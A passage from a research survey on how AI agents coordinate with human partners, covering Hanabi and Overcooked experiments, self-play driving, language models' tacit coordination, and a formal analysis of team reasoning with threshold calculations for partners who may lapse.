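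Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so its score with similar agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

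### Reasoning up from a random partner

Another way to avoid private codes is *k-level reasoning*, which builds a series of players, each a best response to the one before:

1. Level 0 chooses legal moves at random.
2. Level 1 learns to play with level 0. A random partner's hint about red carries almost no information except which cards are red, so a secret meaning for "red" would earn nothing.
3. Level 2 learns to play with level 1. Its partner takes hints literally, so it is worth giving hints that help the partner recognize playable cards.
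4. Level 3 has a partner who tends to point out playable cards, so it can start to play a hinted card before it knows exactly what the card is.

By level 3 the players have a convention, but it developed from the literal content of hints. Another training run that starts from the same random player should arrive at a similar one.

Hu and colleagues had tried k-level reasoning without success. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that it had failed because the levels were trained one at a time. A level 5 agent trained this way scored 22.8 with the level 4 agent it had trained with, but 17.0 with level 4 agents from other runs, because it had learned the accidental habits of one fixed partner. When the researchers trained all the levels at the same time, the scores were 23.5 and 23.2.

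This seems to conflict with the Overcooked results, where frozen partners helped, but Fictitious Co-Play has 96 frozen partners and each level here had only one. Training the levels together also exposes each agent to many versions of the level below, including early ones that act fairly randomly.

Cui and colleagues added a final agent that learned to play with all the levels. It scored 16.6 with a clone of human players, while Other-Play scored 8.6.

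Off-belief learning also trains agents level by level, but it changes what the agent believes instead of whom it plays with. At level 1, the agent interprets past moves as if a random player had made them, but expects sensible play from then on. It therefore doesn't have to train with a partner that ruins nearly every game, as level 1 agents do in k-level reasoning. Two copies of a level 1 off-belief agent score about 21, compared with about 4 for two copies of the level 1 k-level agent made by Cui and colleagues.

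### The same score, a worse partner

People may not like an agent even if they score well with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with the Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. Participants didn't know which was which. Scores did not differ significantly ($p = .71$), but participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and felt that it understood them better.

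Experienced players disliked the Other-Play agent most. The three people who reached 24 points with it all expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, although their total scores were much higher with Other-Play (57 against 28, 68 against 48 and 70 against 35). One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

A larger experiment suggests that not all learned agents have this problem. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 241 people each played with two of eight agents. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, and people preferred them to the rule-based agents. Other-Play again did poorly, even though it had the best average score with unfamiliar artificial partners.

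The team's score was only weakly related to its rating ($r = 0.20$ without an agent that played at random). People reacted badly to moves that looked plainly wrong, such as discarding a card that the agent knew it could play. Siu and colleagues estimate that making this mistake on one more turn in a hundred is associated with a drop of 9 points on a 35-point scale. That estimate is uncertain because no agent except the random one made the mistake on more than about one turn in 200. But people could also press a button to mark a questionable move. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent had known that the card wouldn't fit.

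### Learning from human games

None of the learned agents in these experiments used human data. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 240,000 games from an online board-game site to train a clone of the site's players. They then trained one agent as a best response to the clone, as in the 2019 Overcooked study. The agent scored 23.2 with the clone, but the clone was a weaker player than that score suggests, so the agent may have learned to exploit the clone's mistakes.

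Their new agent, piKL3, begins with a better human model, which uses search to imitate players at several levels of skill. It then learns a best response to this model, but with a penalty for unusual moves. When it estimates the value of a position, it assumes that its own next move will be

$$\arg\max_a \left[ Q(a) + \lambda \ln \pi_{BC}(a) \right],$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected score after action $a$ and $\pi_{BC}(a)$ is the probability that the clone would choose it. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1. If people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the rarer move has to be worth at least $0.1 \times \ln 9$, or about 0.22 points, more. The agent therefore stays with familiar moves when the choice hardly matters. During play, it also searches ahead to avoid serious mistakes.

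The researchers recruited 56 people, each of whom played one game with a human expert and one with each agent, without knowing who their partner was:

| Self-rated skill | People | With a human expert | With the best response to the clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 17 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| Everyone, including two newcomers | 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

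The two agents did about equally well, and their lead over human experts is uncertain because the standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points. The averages in the last row also combine groups with very different scores. Experts did far better with one another than with either agent, probably because they knew the same conventions, but those conventions helped little with a beginner.

In a second test, experts played repeatedly with the two agents and averaged 22.2 with piKL3 and 21.2 with the best response to the clone ($p = .097$).

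Experiments like these are expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built proxy humans that other researchers can use for testing. They first cloned players from 101,096 two-player games. The clones were brittle, and pairs of them scored zero in 11% to 18% of games. The researchers then improved them by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clones' choices. The final proxies almost never scored zero, and their first choice still matched the human player's move 63% of the time.

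Other researchers may train on only 1,858 of these games, and can't download the proxies. A selection of the first results shows how much the amount of data matters:

| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone | All | 22.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 |
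| Other-Play | None | 13.9 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.2 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.1 |

Off-belief learning, which used no human data, did better than the best response trained on a small amount of it. The agent that used all the games did best, but this test favors it because the proxies learned from the same games. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies with live players.

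The challenge also measures how well each agent's policy predicts human moves. Among the agents that used only the public games or no human data, the small clone predicted best and scored worst, while the best response trained with such a clone predicted very badly and scored 19.4. Playing like a person is clearly a different skill from playing well with one, which is a reason to be careful with the 2019 argument that self-play agents fail because they predict people badly.

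### Reading too much into a move

People make assumptions about their partner as well. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how much better players do than the literal content of the hints would predict. For each card played, they calculate the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that it will fail, given only the hints and the visible cards, and compare it with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

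$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

The gap was 26.2 percentage points in human pairs, which suggests that partners conveyed a good deal more than the literal content of their hints. A gap also appears when a partner only hints at playable cards, so it doesn't prove that the pair shared an elaborate code.

The researchers also analyzed games between people and three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do, and the third, Outer, did not. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards with a literal failure probability of about 40%. With one of the intent-based agents, 14% of these cards failed, compared with 34% with Outer. People may have expected Outer's hints to mean more than they did. Two participants made over half of the plays, but the contrast with Outer also appeared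 when the researchers compared games by the same person.

A robot that learns what a person wants can make the same mistake. Suppose a person likes either only onions or both onions and tomatoes, with equal probability, and the robot sees them take an onion. If people choose at random among the things they like, the probability that this person likes only onions is 2/3. But if the robot assumes that the person is teaching it, it will reason that someone who likes both would have taken a tomato to show this. It then becomes certain that the person dislikes tomatoes, although they may have taken the onion just to eat it.

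Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer. Let $H_1$ be a person who isn't trying to teach and $R_1$ the robot's best response to them. Let $H_2$ be a teacher who responds optimally to $R_1$, and $R_2$ the robot that responds optimally to this teacher. Since the person and the robot share a payoff,

$$J(H_2,R_2) \ge J(H_2,R_1) \ge J(H_1,R_1) \ge J(H_1,R_2).$$

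Each step follows from the definition of a best response. The robot that expects a teacher does best with one and worst without one. The literal robot $R_1$ never does worse than $J(H_1,R_1)$ with either person, so it is the safer choice when the designer doesn't know which person to expect. The four players are successive steps of k-level reasoning, and the result shows that a higher level isn't always better. But the result covers only these two kinds of people, and a real person may be neither.

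Higher levels bring agents closer to human play in Hanabi. The convention gap rose from 1.6 points for level 1 off-belief agents to 21.7 for level 5. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) found that most of the remaining difference from human play came from a few rare situations, especially hints that prompt the partner to play a card other than the one they point to. For cards played right after a color hint about a different card, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for level 5 agents. The human games come from a website whose community teaches its conventions, so an agent may be unable to work them out by reasoning up from random play.

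### Driving

Drivers have their own destinations, so traffic isn't strictly a common-payoff game, but everyone wants to avoid a crash. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, train simulated drivers by self-play with a small penalty for departing from a model that imitates human driving. That model needed only 30 minutes of human driving data. The training method closely resembles the penalty in piKL3, and Dizdarević and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their proxies. The resulting agents reached their goals 93% of the time, collided 3% of the time, and did better than ordinary self-play agents on indirect measures of coordination with human drivers.

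In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) used no human data. Their agents drove 1.6 billion kilometers in simulation with copies of themselves, then beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, including scenes recorded from real traffic.

The scale of the training probably isn't the whole explanation, since more self-play can just make a Hanabi agent better at using its own conventions. The simulated drivers also had different vehicles and priorities, so copies of one policy could behave quite differently, much as they do when the kitchen keeps changing. The road also settles many of the choices that self-play would otherwise make arbitrarily, such as which side to drive on, which lane markings show but nothing in the corridor does. The benchmarks are also easier than live traffic in one respect, because the agent's actions can't confuse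 a recorded driver.

### Language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they might know which choice people find obvious. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions and about 50 people in each city. Players succeeded by giving the same answer as someone they couldn't talk to.

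If $m_j$ of $n$ players choose option $j$, the probability that two of them match is

$$\sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The researchers multiply this by the number of options, so that random choice gives about 1. When explicitly told to coordinate, the models did about as well with one another as people in Amsterdam did, but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. They tended to rely on cues such as the position of an option, while people used cultural associations. When asked to choose the most culturally relevant option, the models matched or exceeded the human level. More reasoning didn't help, and one model often produced a long argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

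A model could score high on this measure and still fail to match a person. If every model chose one answer and every person chose another, each group would coordinate perfectly within itself but never with the other.

Aharon and colleagues also paired models with recorded human choices in a bargaining game. Two players divide disks of different values, and both lose 20% of the value of any disk they disagree about. The human players averaged 18.8 with a smaller model and 32.0 with a larger one, while both models averaged about 28.5. The larger model was evidently a much better partner, although the players' interests partly conflict in this game.

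Hanabi was harder. Dizdarević and colleagues paired DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, with the proxies. It averaged 5.4 points, or 9.9 after reading a description of the players' conventions, and scored zero in at least half of its games in both cases. With three players it averaged over 14, slightly more than any agent trained without the full set of human games. Each result comes from only 100 games and is weak evidence about today's models. Training can also help. Liao and colleagues found that self-play made language models several times better at negotiating with people.

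### When more self-play helps

In both Hanabi and Overcooked, agents that scored highly with copies of themselves did not reliably play well with others, but the remedies don't transfer equally well between the games. Fictitious Co-Play did well with people in some Overcooked studies but scored only 14 with the Hanabi proxies. Its training partners differ in skill and in their signalling conventions, but a new partner may use a convention that none of them had, and learning to handle slow or clumsy play doesn't help the agent work out that convention.

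Driving is the clearest case of self-play succeeding without human data, perhaps because experience can fix most of its difficulties. A driver who has met enough unusual situations can handle a new one by watching the other cars, but a Hanabi player can't see what a hint was supposed to mean. Off-belief learning starts from the hint's literal meaning, which people also understand, and it came within two points of an agent trained on over 100,000 human games. Human data seems most valuable for learning the remaining conventions, which people have taught one another and an outsider can't deduce.

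## Which premises of team reasoning fail with human partners

An expert and a beginner at Hanabi want the same score, but they may read the same hint differently. Two chefs in Overcooked can agree on every step and still deliver fewer soups because one of them is slow. In both cases, a player who does her part of the team's best plan can't count on her partner to do the rest, but for different reasons. Writing team reasoning as an argument with numbered premises helps show which premise is false in each case.

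### The argument

Gold and Sugden call the basic version *simple team reasoning*. From one player's point of view, it goes like this:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. Each member identifies with the group, which means that she thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. Each member wants the team payoff $U$ to be as high as possible.
4. One profile of actions, $A$, gives a higher $U$ than any other.

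Therefore, I should choose my part of $A$.

A *profile* lists one action for each member, so in a long game it is a joint policy. Premises 2 to 4 must also be *common knowledge*, meaning every member knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Two other versions, restricted and circumspect team reasoning, allow for people who don't identify with the group.

Gold (2014) points out in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that the basic idea of team reasoning puts no constraint on the group's objective, so each theory has to add its own assumptions about the team payoff. In a common-payoff game, the shared reward is the obvious choice.

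In Hi-Lo, both players choosing high is the only best profile, so each player should choose high. In the corridor, two profiles tie for best, so premise 4 is false and no conclusion follows. Gold and Sugden don't try to settle what a team reasoner should do when profiles tie.

Team reasoning can settle Hi-Lo, which ordinary game theory can't, because its conclusion doesn't depend on what a player expects her partner to do. She can safely ignore those expectations only because the premises are also true of her partner, so a rational partner will reach the matching conclusion.

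The argument also needs a premise that Gold and Sugden don't list:

5. Each member can carry out her part of $A$.

Theories of team reasoning assume that each player chooses an available action and that the chosen action then happens. This is harmless in Hi-Lo, where anyone can choose high. But delivering a soup on time takes some skill, so a player may choose to do it and fail.

### Matching failures to premises

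Most of the failures in the experiments with human partners, proxies and unfamiliar agents fit one of these premises:

| What goes wrong | Premise it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person tests the agent instead of cooking | 2 or 3 | Some of the games excluded from the 2019 study |
| The person has a different aim | 3 | A preference for tomatoes in Distant Tomato |
| The partners follow rival conventions | 4 | Clockwise or counterclockwise in Coordination Ring |
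| Only one player knows what the best plan is | Common knowledge of 4 | Hidden recipes in OvercookedV2 |
| The person is slow or unskilled | 5 | The proxy human that the coupled planner expected to move faster |
| The agent has poor state coverage | None | The button game |

The first row has two entries because the recordings don't show which one applies. Someone who blocks the agent may not think of the pair as a team, or may not care about the team's score.

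Premise 4 is stricter than it needs to be. In the button game, Alice can press any button, so there are many best profiles, but the same rule for Bob (an even-numbered bulb means a cat) works with all of them. Ties between best profiles cause trouble only when parts taken from different profiles don't fit together, as when one walker steps right and the other steps left.

Bob guesses wrong with a new Alice because he never saw most of the bulbs in training. He and Alice share a reward, and he is able to follow a rule that works with any Alice. His mistakes come from a defect in the agent and would remain even if every premise of team reasoning were true.

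In Overcooked, however, poor coverage and false premises usually harm performance together. The agent stays in familiar situations while both chefs follow the plan it learned. When the person does something else, perhaps because she is slow or prefers to walk the other way round, the false premise leads the agent into an unfamiliar situation. How badly it then plays depends on how well training prepared it for that situation. The experiment with saved states closed much of the cross-play gap, but the premises could still have failed all the time, and its agents may just have recovered better afterward.

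### Is team reasoning at fault?

A self-play agent behaves as if the premises always held, so its poor scores with people may look like evidence against team reasoning.

But the agent arrives at its policy by adjusting to its partner while the partner adjusts to it, without ever considering what "we" should do. In Hi-Lo, if the partner chooses high with probability $p$, high earns $2p$ and low earns $1-p$, so low is the better reply whenever $p$ is below one third. Two copies that start with $p$ below one third may both settle on low, which no team reasoner would choose.

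The coupled planner is a better test because it does look for the best joint plan and then take its own part in it. Its low scores with the proxy human therefore count more directly against using simple team reasoning in an agent. Premise 5 was false in those games, though, and a sound way of reasoning can give bad advice if it starts from a false premise. Still, if the premises are rarely true of a stranger in a kitchen, the argument is of little use to an agent that has to cook with strangers.

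People also do extremely well in Hi-Lo, the game that team reasoning was meant to explain. Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley gave 56 Dutch students two versions of the game. The ratio of the high payoff to the low one was 10 to 1 in one version and only 10 to 9 in the other. In each version, 54 of the 56 students chose high.

A common explanation of why kitchens are harder than Hi-Lo is that Hi-Lo has one best plan, while a kitchen has many that are almost equally good. Near-best plans probably cause trouble mainly because players can't tell which is best or be confident that their partners have picked the same one. The students in the second game weren't bothered by a difference of one part in ten because they could see both payoffs, but a chef can't look up how many soups each route would produce.

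### Why people choose high

This success supports team reasoning only if people succeed by reasoning as a team. They could instead be assuming that their partner chooses at random and picking the best reply. With payoffs of 2 and 1, choosing high against a random partner earns 1 on average, and choosing low earns one half. *Cognitive hierarchy* theories build on this idea much as k-level reasoning does in Hanabi. They predict that every player above the bottom level, where players choose at random, will choose high.

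Gold and Colman object that a player can't rationally justify choosing high by assuming that her partner is equally likely to choose either option. If this reasoning were sound, the partner could follow it too and would certainly choose high, which contradicts the assumption. The objection seems right, but people might still reason this way.

Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, tested the two explanations with a game in which they lead to different choices. Two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount, and otherwise both lose the larger number. The team does best if both pick 10. Against a partner who picks at random, the average result of choosing $i$ is

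$$\frac{5i - i^2 - 110}{20}.$$

The best replies to a random partner are 2 and 3, which lose 5.2 on average, while 10 loses 8. Of 44 people in Amsterdam, 64% picked 10 and only 7% picked 2 or 3. When a computer chose the partner's number at random, just six of the same 44 people picked 10, but only 11% picked 2 or 3. The most common choice was 1, which is never better than 2 on average. Even with a random partner, few people could find the best reply.

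Self-play and team reasoning may also lead to different choices in this game. Bardsley and Ule simulated players who kept shifting toward whatever did better against the other player's current choices, with some random error. Far more starting points led them to favor 1, 2 or 3 than to favor 10. Although the simulation didn't use reinforcement learning, an agent and its copy adjust to each other in a similar way, so they could easily miss the plan that most people found.

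The experiment counts strongly against the random partner as the main explanation, but Gold and Colman describe three other alternatives to team reasoning that remain possible. In *social projection*, people expect others to choose as they do. In *Stackelberg reasoning*, they choose as if their partner could foresee their choice and respond to it. In *virtual bargaining*, they choose what the two would have agreed on if they could have talked. All three also lead people to choose 10, so that choice doesn't show that they used team reasoning.

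Games in which several options tie for best give more mixed results. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) found strong support for team reasoning in one of two experiments and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in the other. A typical game had four options that paid 10 and one that paid 9, with labels that did little to distinguish the 10s. As in the lever game from the Other-Play research, which has more levers, the team does better if both players choose the 9. A player responding to a partner who chooses at random would choose a 10.

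*Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) reports that large majorities in Amsterdam made the team's best choice in games of this type. In Nottingham, people spread their choices about evenly over all the options, which neither theory predicts. The Amsterdam participants had also played games in which the odd one out was the natural choice, which may have given them the idea. In their own experiment, Faillo and colleagues found less team reasoning when the team's best option paid less than each of the others. They doubt that any single theory can explain how people coordinate. So a person may not match the choice of an Other-Play agent that reliably pulls the odd lever.

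Newer evidence comes from games in which no plausible guess about the partner would explain cooperation. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, had 100 people claim valuable discs on a grid. A player received the value of every disc that she claimed and her partner didn't, so claiming all of them was at least as good for her as any other choice, whatever her partner did. Yet only 35% to 63% of players claimed everything, depending on the game, and more than half did so in only four of the 24 games. Most of the others claimed one share of the most equal way to divide all the discs between the two players. Concern for fairness might explain some of this, since the players' interests partly conflicted, unlike in Overcooked.

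The evidence suggests that people can reason as a team, and often do when the best plan is easy to see. The evidence from harder games is weaker. *Explaining strategic coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) compared several of these theories using games with larger payoff tables. Faillo and colleagues see some team reasoning in the results, but note that many players seemed to choose at random or to respond as if their partner did, perhaps because the tables were too hard to work through.

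In a second experiment, Bardsley and Ule made the team's best number harder to work out. In one version, players had to find the $x$ for which $9^x = 59{,}049$ (it is 5). Across three versions and 90 people, 49% chose the best number with a human partner, and 49% chose it with a computer that was certain to do the same. About half therefore didn't choose it even when they had no reason to doubt their partner, most likely because they hadn't worked it out. Some did seem to worry about the other person's arithmetic, since 26 of the 35 people who changed their number between the two conditions chose a lower one with the human.

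### Planning for the wrong team

A defender of team reasoning can reply that premise 5 was part of the theory all along. Bacharach's definition refers to the best *feasible* combination of actions, and a plan that a person can't carry out isn't feasible. On this view, self-play finds a good plan for the wrong team, one made up of two copies of the agent. Let $\Pi_A$ be the set of policies that the agent can carry out and $\Pi_H$ the set that the person can. At its best, self-play solves the first of these problems, when the mixed team needs the second:

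$$\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi_A,\; \pi_2 \in \Pi_A} J(\pi_1, \pi_2), \qquad \max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi_A,\; \pi_2 \in \Pi_H} J(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

Suppose a joint plan is worth 8 if the partner does her part and 1 if she doesn't, and a safe option is worth 6. Two copies of a skilled agent should try the plan. But if the partner's part has seven steps and a person gets each one right only 80% of the time, the attempt is worth about 2.5. She can choose to attempt the plan but can't guarantee that it succeeds, so the best feasible profile for this team is the safe option. An agent that tries the plan because it assumes a skilled partner loses about 3.5 points on average.

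The reply defends the theory well, but it makes the agent's job much harder because the agent must now know the person's limits. Even careful estimates of those limits can be far off, as Simmons and colleagues found with their artificial Lunar Lander players.

It is also unclear which policies $\Pi_H$, the description of a person's limits, should include. If it contains every policy that the agent can follow, the second problem becomes the same as the first. If it contains only the policy that the person actually follows, she has no choice left to make, and the solution is a best response to her. Carroll and colleagues were aiming for such a response when they trained an agent with a human model. Team reasoning adds something only between these extremes, where the person could follow several policies and the agent expects her to choose the one that is best for the team.

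That expectation can be wrong even if the agent knows what she is able to do. The chef standing near the dishes in Asymmetric Advantages can turn round to fetch an onion, but it doesn't occur to her. Walking clockwise, walking counterclockwise and making tomato soup are all feasible too. Allowing for human limits repairs only premise 5.

In *Team Reasoning as a Guide to Coordination*, Lahno and Lahno (2014) tested whether people change their plans when a partner may be unable to do her part. Pairs of students in Frankfurt first played five rounds of Hi-Lo, with payoffs of 5 and 4 euros each. All but one pair chose the better option every time. In the next round, a virtual die roll could force a player to take the worse option. The players knew the odds, but not whether their partner had been free to choose.

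| Who might be forced | Chance | Average if both choose the better option when free | If both choose the worse option | Free players who chose the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 1/6 | 4.17 | 4 | 81% |
| One player | 1/3 | 3.33 | 4 | 42% |
| Both players | 1/6 each | 3.58 | 4 | 67% |

A team reasoner would choose the better option only in the first case. Fewer people chose it when the risk to one player doubled, but when both players were at risk, 67% of those who were free to choose stayed with it. The last group had only 20 people, so this figure is rough. Lahno and Lahno suggest that habit from the earlier rounds played a part. A player who found she was free to choose may also have thought only about the risk to her partner. A team reasoner wouldn't do this, because her partner can't know that she was free.

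If that figure is about right, an agent that worked out the best feasible profile would have done badly in this group. Paired with one of these people and free to choose, it would have earned about 1.8 euros on average by taking the worse option, as the team's best plan requires, and about 2.8 euros by staying with the option that most people chose. Even with exact knowledge of its partner's limits, the agent would have earned less by following the plan, because most of the people did not follow it.

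## Designing team reasoning for a partner who may fall short

An agent playing with Lahno and Lahno's students would have earned more by replying to what most of them did than by following the team's best plan. But an agent that only replies to people never gets a better plan started. A designer can choose among four rules that handle this problem differently:

1. *Ideal plan.* The agent finds the joint policy that would be best if both players carried it out perfectly, and does its part regardless.
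2. *Best response.* The agent predicts the human's policy, $\hat{\pi}_H$, and chooses its own to solve $\max_{\pi_A} J(\pi_A, \hat{\pi}_H)$.
3. *Circumspect plan.* The agent looks for the best plan for the team, allowing for a known chance that a member won't follow it.
4. *Feasible plan.* The agent solves $\max_{\pi_A,\, \pi_H \in \Pi_H} J(\pi_A, \pi_H)$, where $\Pi_H$ contains the policies that the human can carry out, and then plays its part.

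The circumspect plan comes from the theory of team reasoning, which has two ways of dealing with people who don't think as team members. In *restricted team reasoning*, as Gold and Sugden define it, the team reasoners know who these people are and choose the best combination of their own actions, given what the others will do. The philosopher Donald Regan proposed a similar moral rule, under which each person should cooperate "with whoever else is co-operating".

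In a pair, restricted team reasoning is the same as a best response when the human isn't reasoning as a team member, because the agent is the only member left. The rule differs from a best response only in larger teams. For example, two robots working around a distracted cook would choose their best joint plan, instead of each responding separately to everyone else.

In *circumspect team reasoning*, each person reasons as a team member with independent probability $\omega$, and nobody knows in advance who will. A *protocol* gives every person an action, but only the team reasoners follow it. They choose the protocol with the highest expected payoff, allowing for what everyone else will do. Gold and Sugden compare them to members of an underground organization who have all sworn the same oath but can identify only a few of their fellow members.

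In Bacharach's theory, $\omega$ is the chance that a person sees the game as a problem "for us". A designer can also use it to model the chance that the person makes a mistake, but this works only for occasional lapses. A slow chef is late with every onion, so it would be wrong to treat each delay as an independent random event.

### Three thresholds in one game

Suppose a Hi-Lo game pays 10 if both players choose high, 6 if both choose low and 0 if they mismatch. A player who lapses chooses low. How reliable must the partner be for high to be the right choice?

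Start with the best response to a human who plays high unless she lapses. High pays $10\omega$ on average, and low pays $6(1-\omega)$ because it succeeds only when she lapses. High is better if

$$10\omega > 6(1-\omega), \quad \text{so} \quad \omega > \tfrac{6}{16} = 0.375.$$

Now suppose the agent is sure that it won't lapse itself, and chooses one plan for both players. A plan to play high still pays $10\omega$. But if the plan is to play low, the human plays low whether she follows it or lapses, so the team gets 6 for certain. High is better if

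$$10\omega > 6, \quad \text{so} \quad \omega > 0.6.$$

From the group's viewpoint, either player may lapse. Under the high plan, both follow it with probability $\omega^2$ and get 10. Both lapse with probability $(1-\omega)^2$, which still gives them a match on low. High is therefore better if

$$10\omega^2 + 6(1-\omega)^2 > 6.$$

This simplifies to $16\omega^2 > 12\omega$, so $\omega$ must exceed 0.75. Plans that give the two players different options are never best here.

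| Chance $\omega$ that a player follows the plan | Ideal plan | Best response | One plan, agent sure of itself | One plan, either may lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | High | Low | Low | Low |
| 0.5 | High | High | Low | Low |
| 0.7 | High | High | High | Low |
| 0.8 | High | High | High | High |

The threshold rises from 0.375 to 0.6 because low becomes a better alternative to high. An agent choosing a best response treats the human's rule as fixed, so if it switches to low, it switches alone and usually causes a mismatch. In a joint plan, both players switch, and low never fails. The threshold rises again to 0.75 because the high plan now fails if either player lapses alone.

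The feasible plan does not introduce a new threshold. If the human can always play high, the best plan is high. If every policy she can follow includes a chance $1-\omega$ of slipping into low, the threshold is 0.6, the same as for an agent that is certain of its own play.

For any payoffs $H$ and $L$, the three thresholds are $L/(H+L)$, $L/H$ and $2L/(H+L)$, so the group's threshold is always twice that of a best response. Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, give thresholds with the same ratio, 1/6 and 1/3, for a Prisoner's Dilemma based on Bacharach's theory. The payoffs in their example don't produce these numbers, because the team does better when one person works hard than when nobody does. The numbers hold if a lone cooperator leaves the team worse off than no cooperators would, by a quarter of what full cooperation would gain.

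Their main point also applies to Hi-Lo. Between the two thresholds, players who want the best for the team but each choose only the best reply to the other can get stuck with a worse result. If $\omega$ is 0.5 and both play high unless they lapse, they average 4 points, although they could get 6 by always playing low. Neither has a reason to switch alone, since a player who isn't lapsing averages 5 from high and 3 from low. Team reasoning avoids this by comparing whole plans.

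### Which viewpoint should an agent take?

The right threshold for the agent depends on what the human believes about it, because both have to arrive at the same plan. An agent that is reasoning as a team member knows that it hasn't lapsed, so it might use a threshold of 0.6. But if $\omega$ is 0.7 and the human thinks that either player may lapse, she will choose low on purpose while the agent chooses high, and they will get nothing. If she knew that the agent was reliable, only her own lapses would count, and she would use 0.6 too. Pacuit and Roy say it is still an open question how one should reason after learning that one is a team member.

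Lahno and Lahno's students may have counted only the other player's lapses. With their payoffs, the thresholds become 0.44, 0.80 and 0.89. When both players were at risk, $\omega$ was 0.83, so the group's best plan was to choose low. A player who ignored her own risk would choose high, and most students did. But high is also the best response to a partner who plays high when free, so their choices don't show which way they reasoned.

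These thresholds depend on what people do when they lapse. If a lapsing human tossed a coin instead of playing low, high would be the better choice at every $\omega$ above zero in all three calculations. A designer therefore has to find out how often people abandon a plan and what they do instead. In a kitchen, someone who forgets the plan may well start making soup alone, which is closer to choosing low than to tossing a coin.

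### Where each rule breaks

None of the trained agents follows one of these rules exactly, but many come close:

| Rule | Closest agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal plan | Ordinary self-play, the coupled planner | Pays for every miss |
| Best response | The 2019 human-model agent, Fictitious Co-Play, CooT | May never try a better plan |
| Circumspect plan | Yan and colleagues' agent | Needs a good estimate of $\omega$ |
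| Feasible plan | Simmons and colleagues' agent, Sheng and Paleja's steering agent | Needs the human's limits and a way to convey the plan |

An agent that follows the ideal plan averages 3 points in the Hi-Lo game when $\omega$ is 0.3. A best response to the same human would average 4.2, and a shared plan to play low would pay 6. The coupled planner kept making this kind of mistake even though it replanned.

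The best response has a less visible flaw. Suppose the people in a designer's recordings chose low because their partners did. A model trained on these games correctly predicts low, so the agent plays low too, and the team gets 6 every round. If the person would have switched to high after seeing the agent play it, the team loses 4 points per round. Nothing reveals this loss, because the model's predictions are all correct.

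Carroll and colleagues suggested periodically collecting new games between people and the current agent and retraining the human model on them. This would correct many of the model's errors, but not this one, because the new games would also show people playing low. They also suggested keeping several human models and choosing the most likely one during play. That would help the agent respond to each person but would not give it a reason to lead.

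Yan and colleagues' agent resembles a circumspect planner because it trains with a copy of itself that makes random mistakes. The copy errs on individual moves, whereas in Bacharach's theory a person either reasons as a team member or doesn't. The agent still did much better with people than ordinary self-play did in Kang and colleagues' study. Allowing for lapses, even roughly, seems to help, although the mistakes also led the agent into more varied situations, which may explain some of the improvement. Since the agent and its copy learn by replying to each other, they could still fall into the trap that Pacuit and Roy describe.

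Underestimating or overestimating $\omega$ can lower the group's payoff. A team that estimates 0.7 when the true value is 0.9 will choose low and get 6, although choosing high would have averaged about 8.2. If it estimates 0.8 and the true value is 0.5, it will choose high and average 4 instead of 6.

In *Simulation of Group Agency*, Noichl and Marx (2023) simulated team reasoners that estimated $\omega$ from their payoffs. They placed 100 players on a grid, where each repeatedly played its neighbors without knowing which one it was facing. In Hi-Lo, a player couldn't tell from a single payoff whether its partner was a team reasoner, because other players also sometimes chose high. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only team reasoners cooperated, so a partner's cooperation identified it as one.

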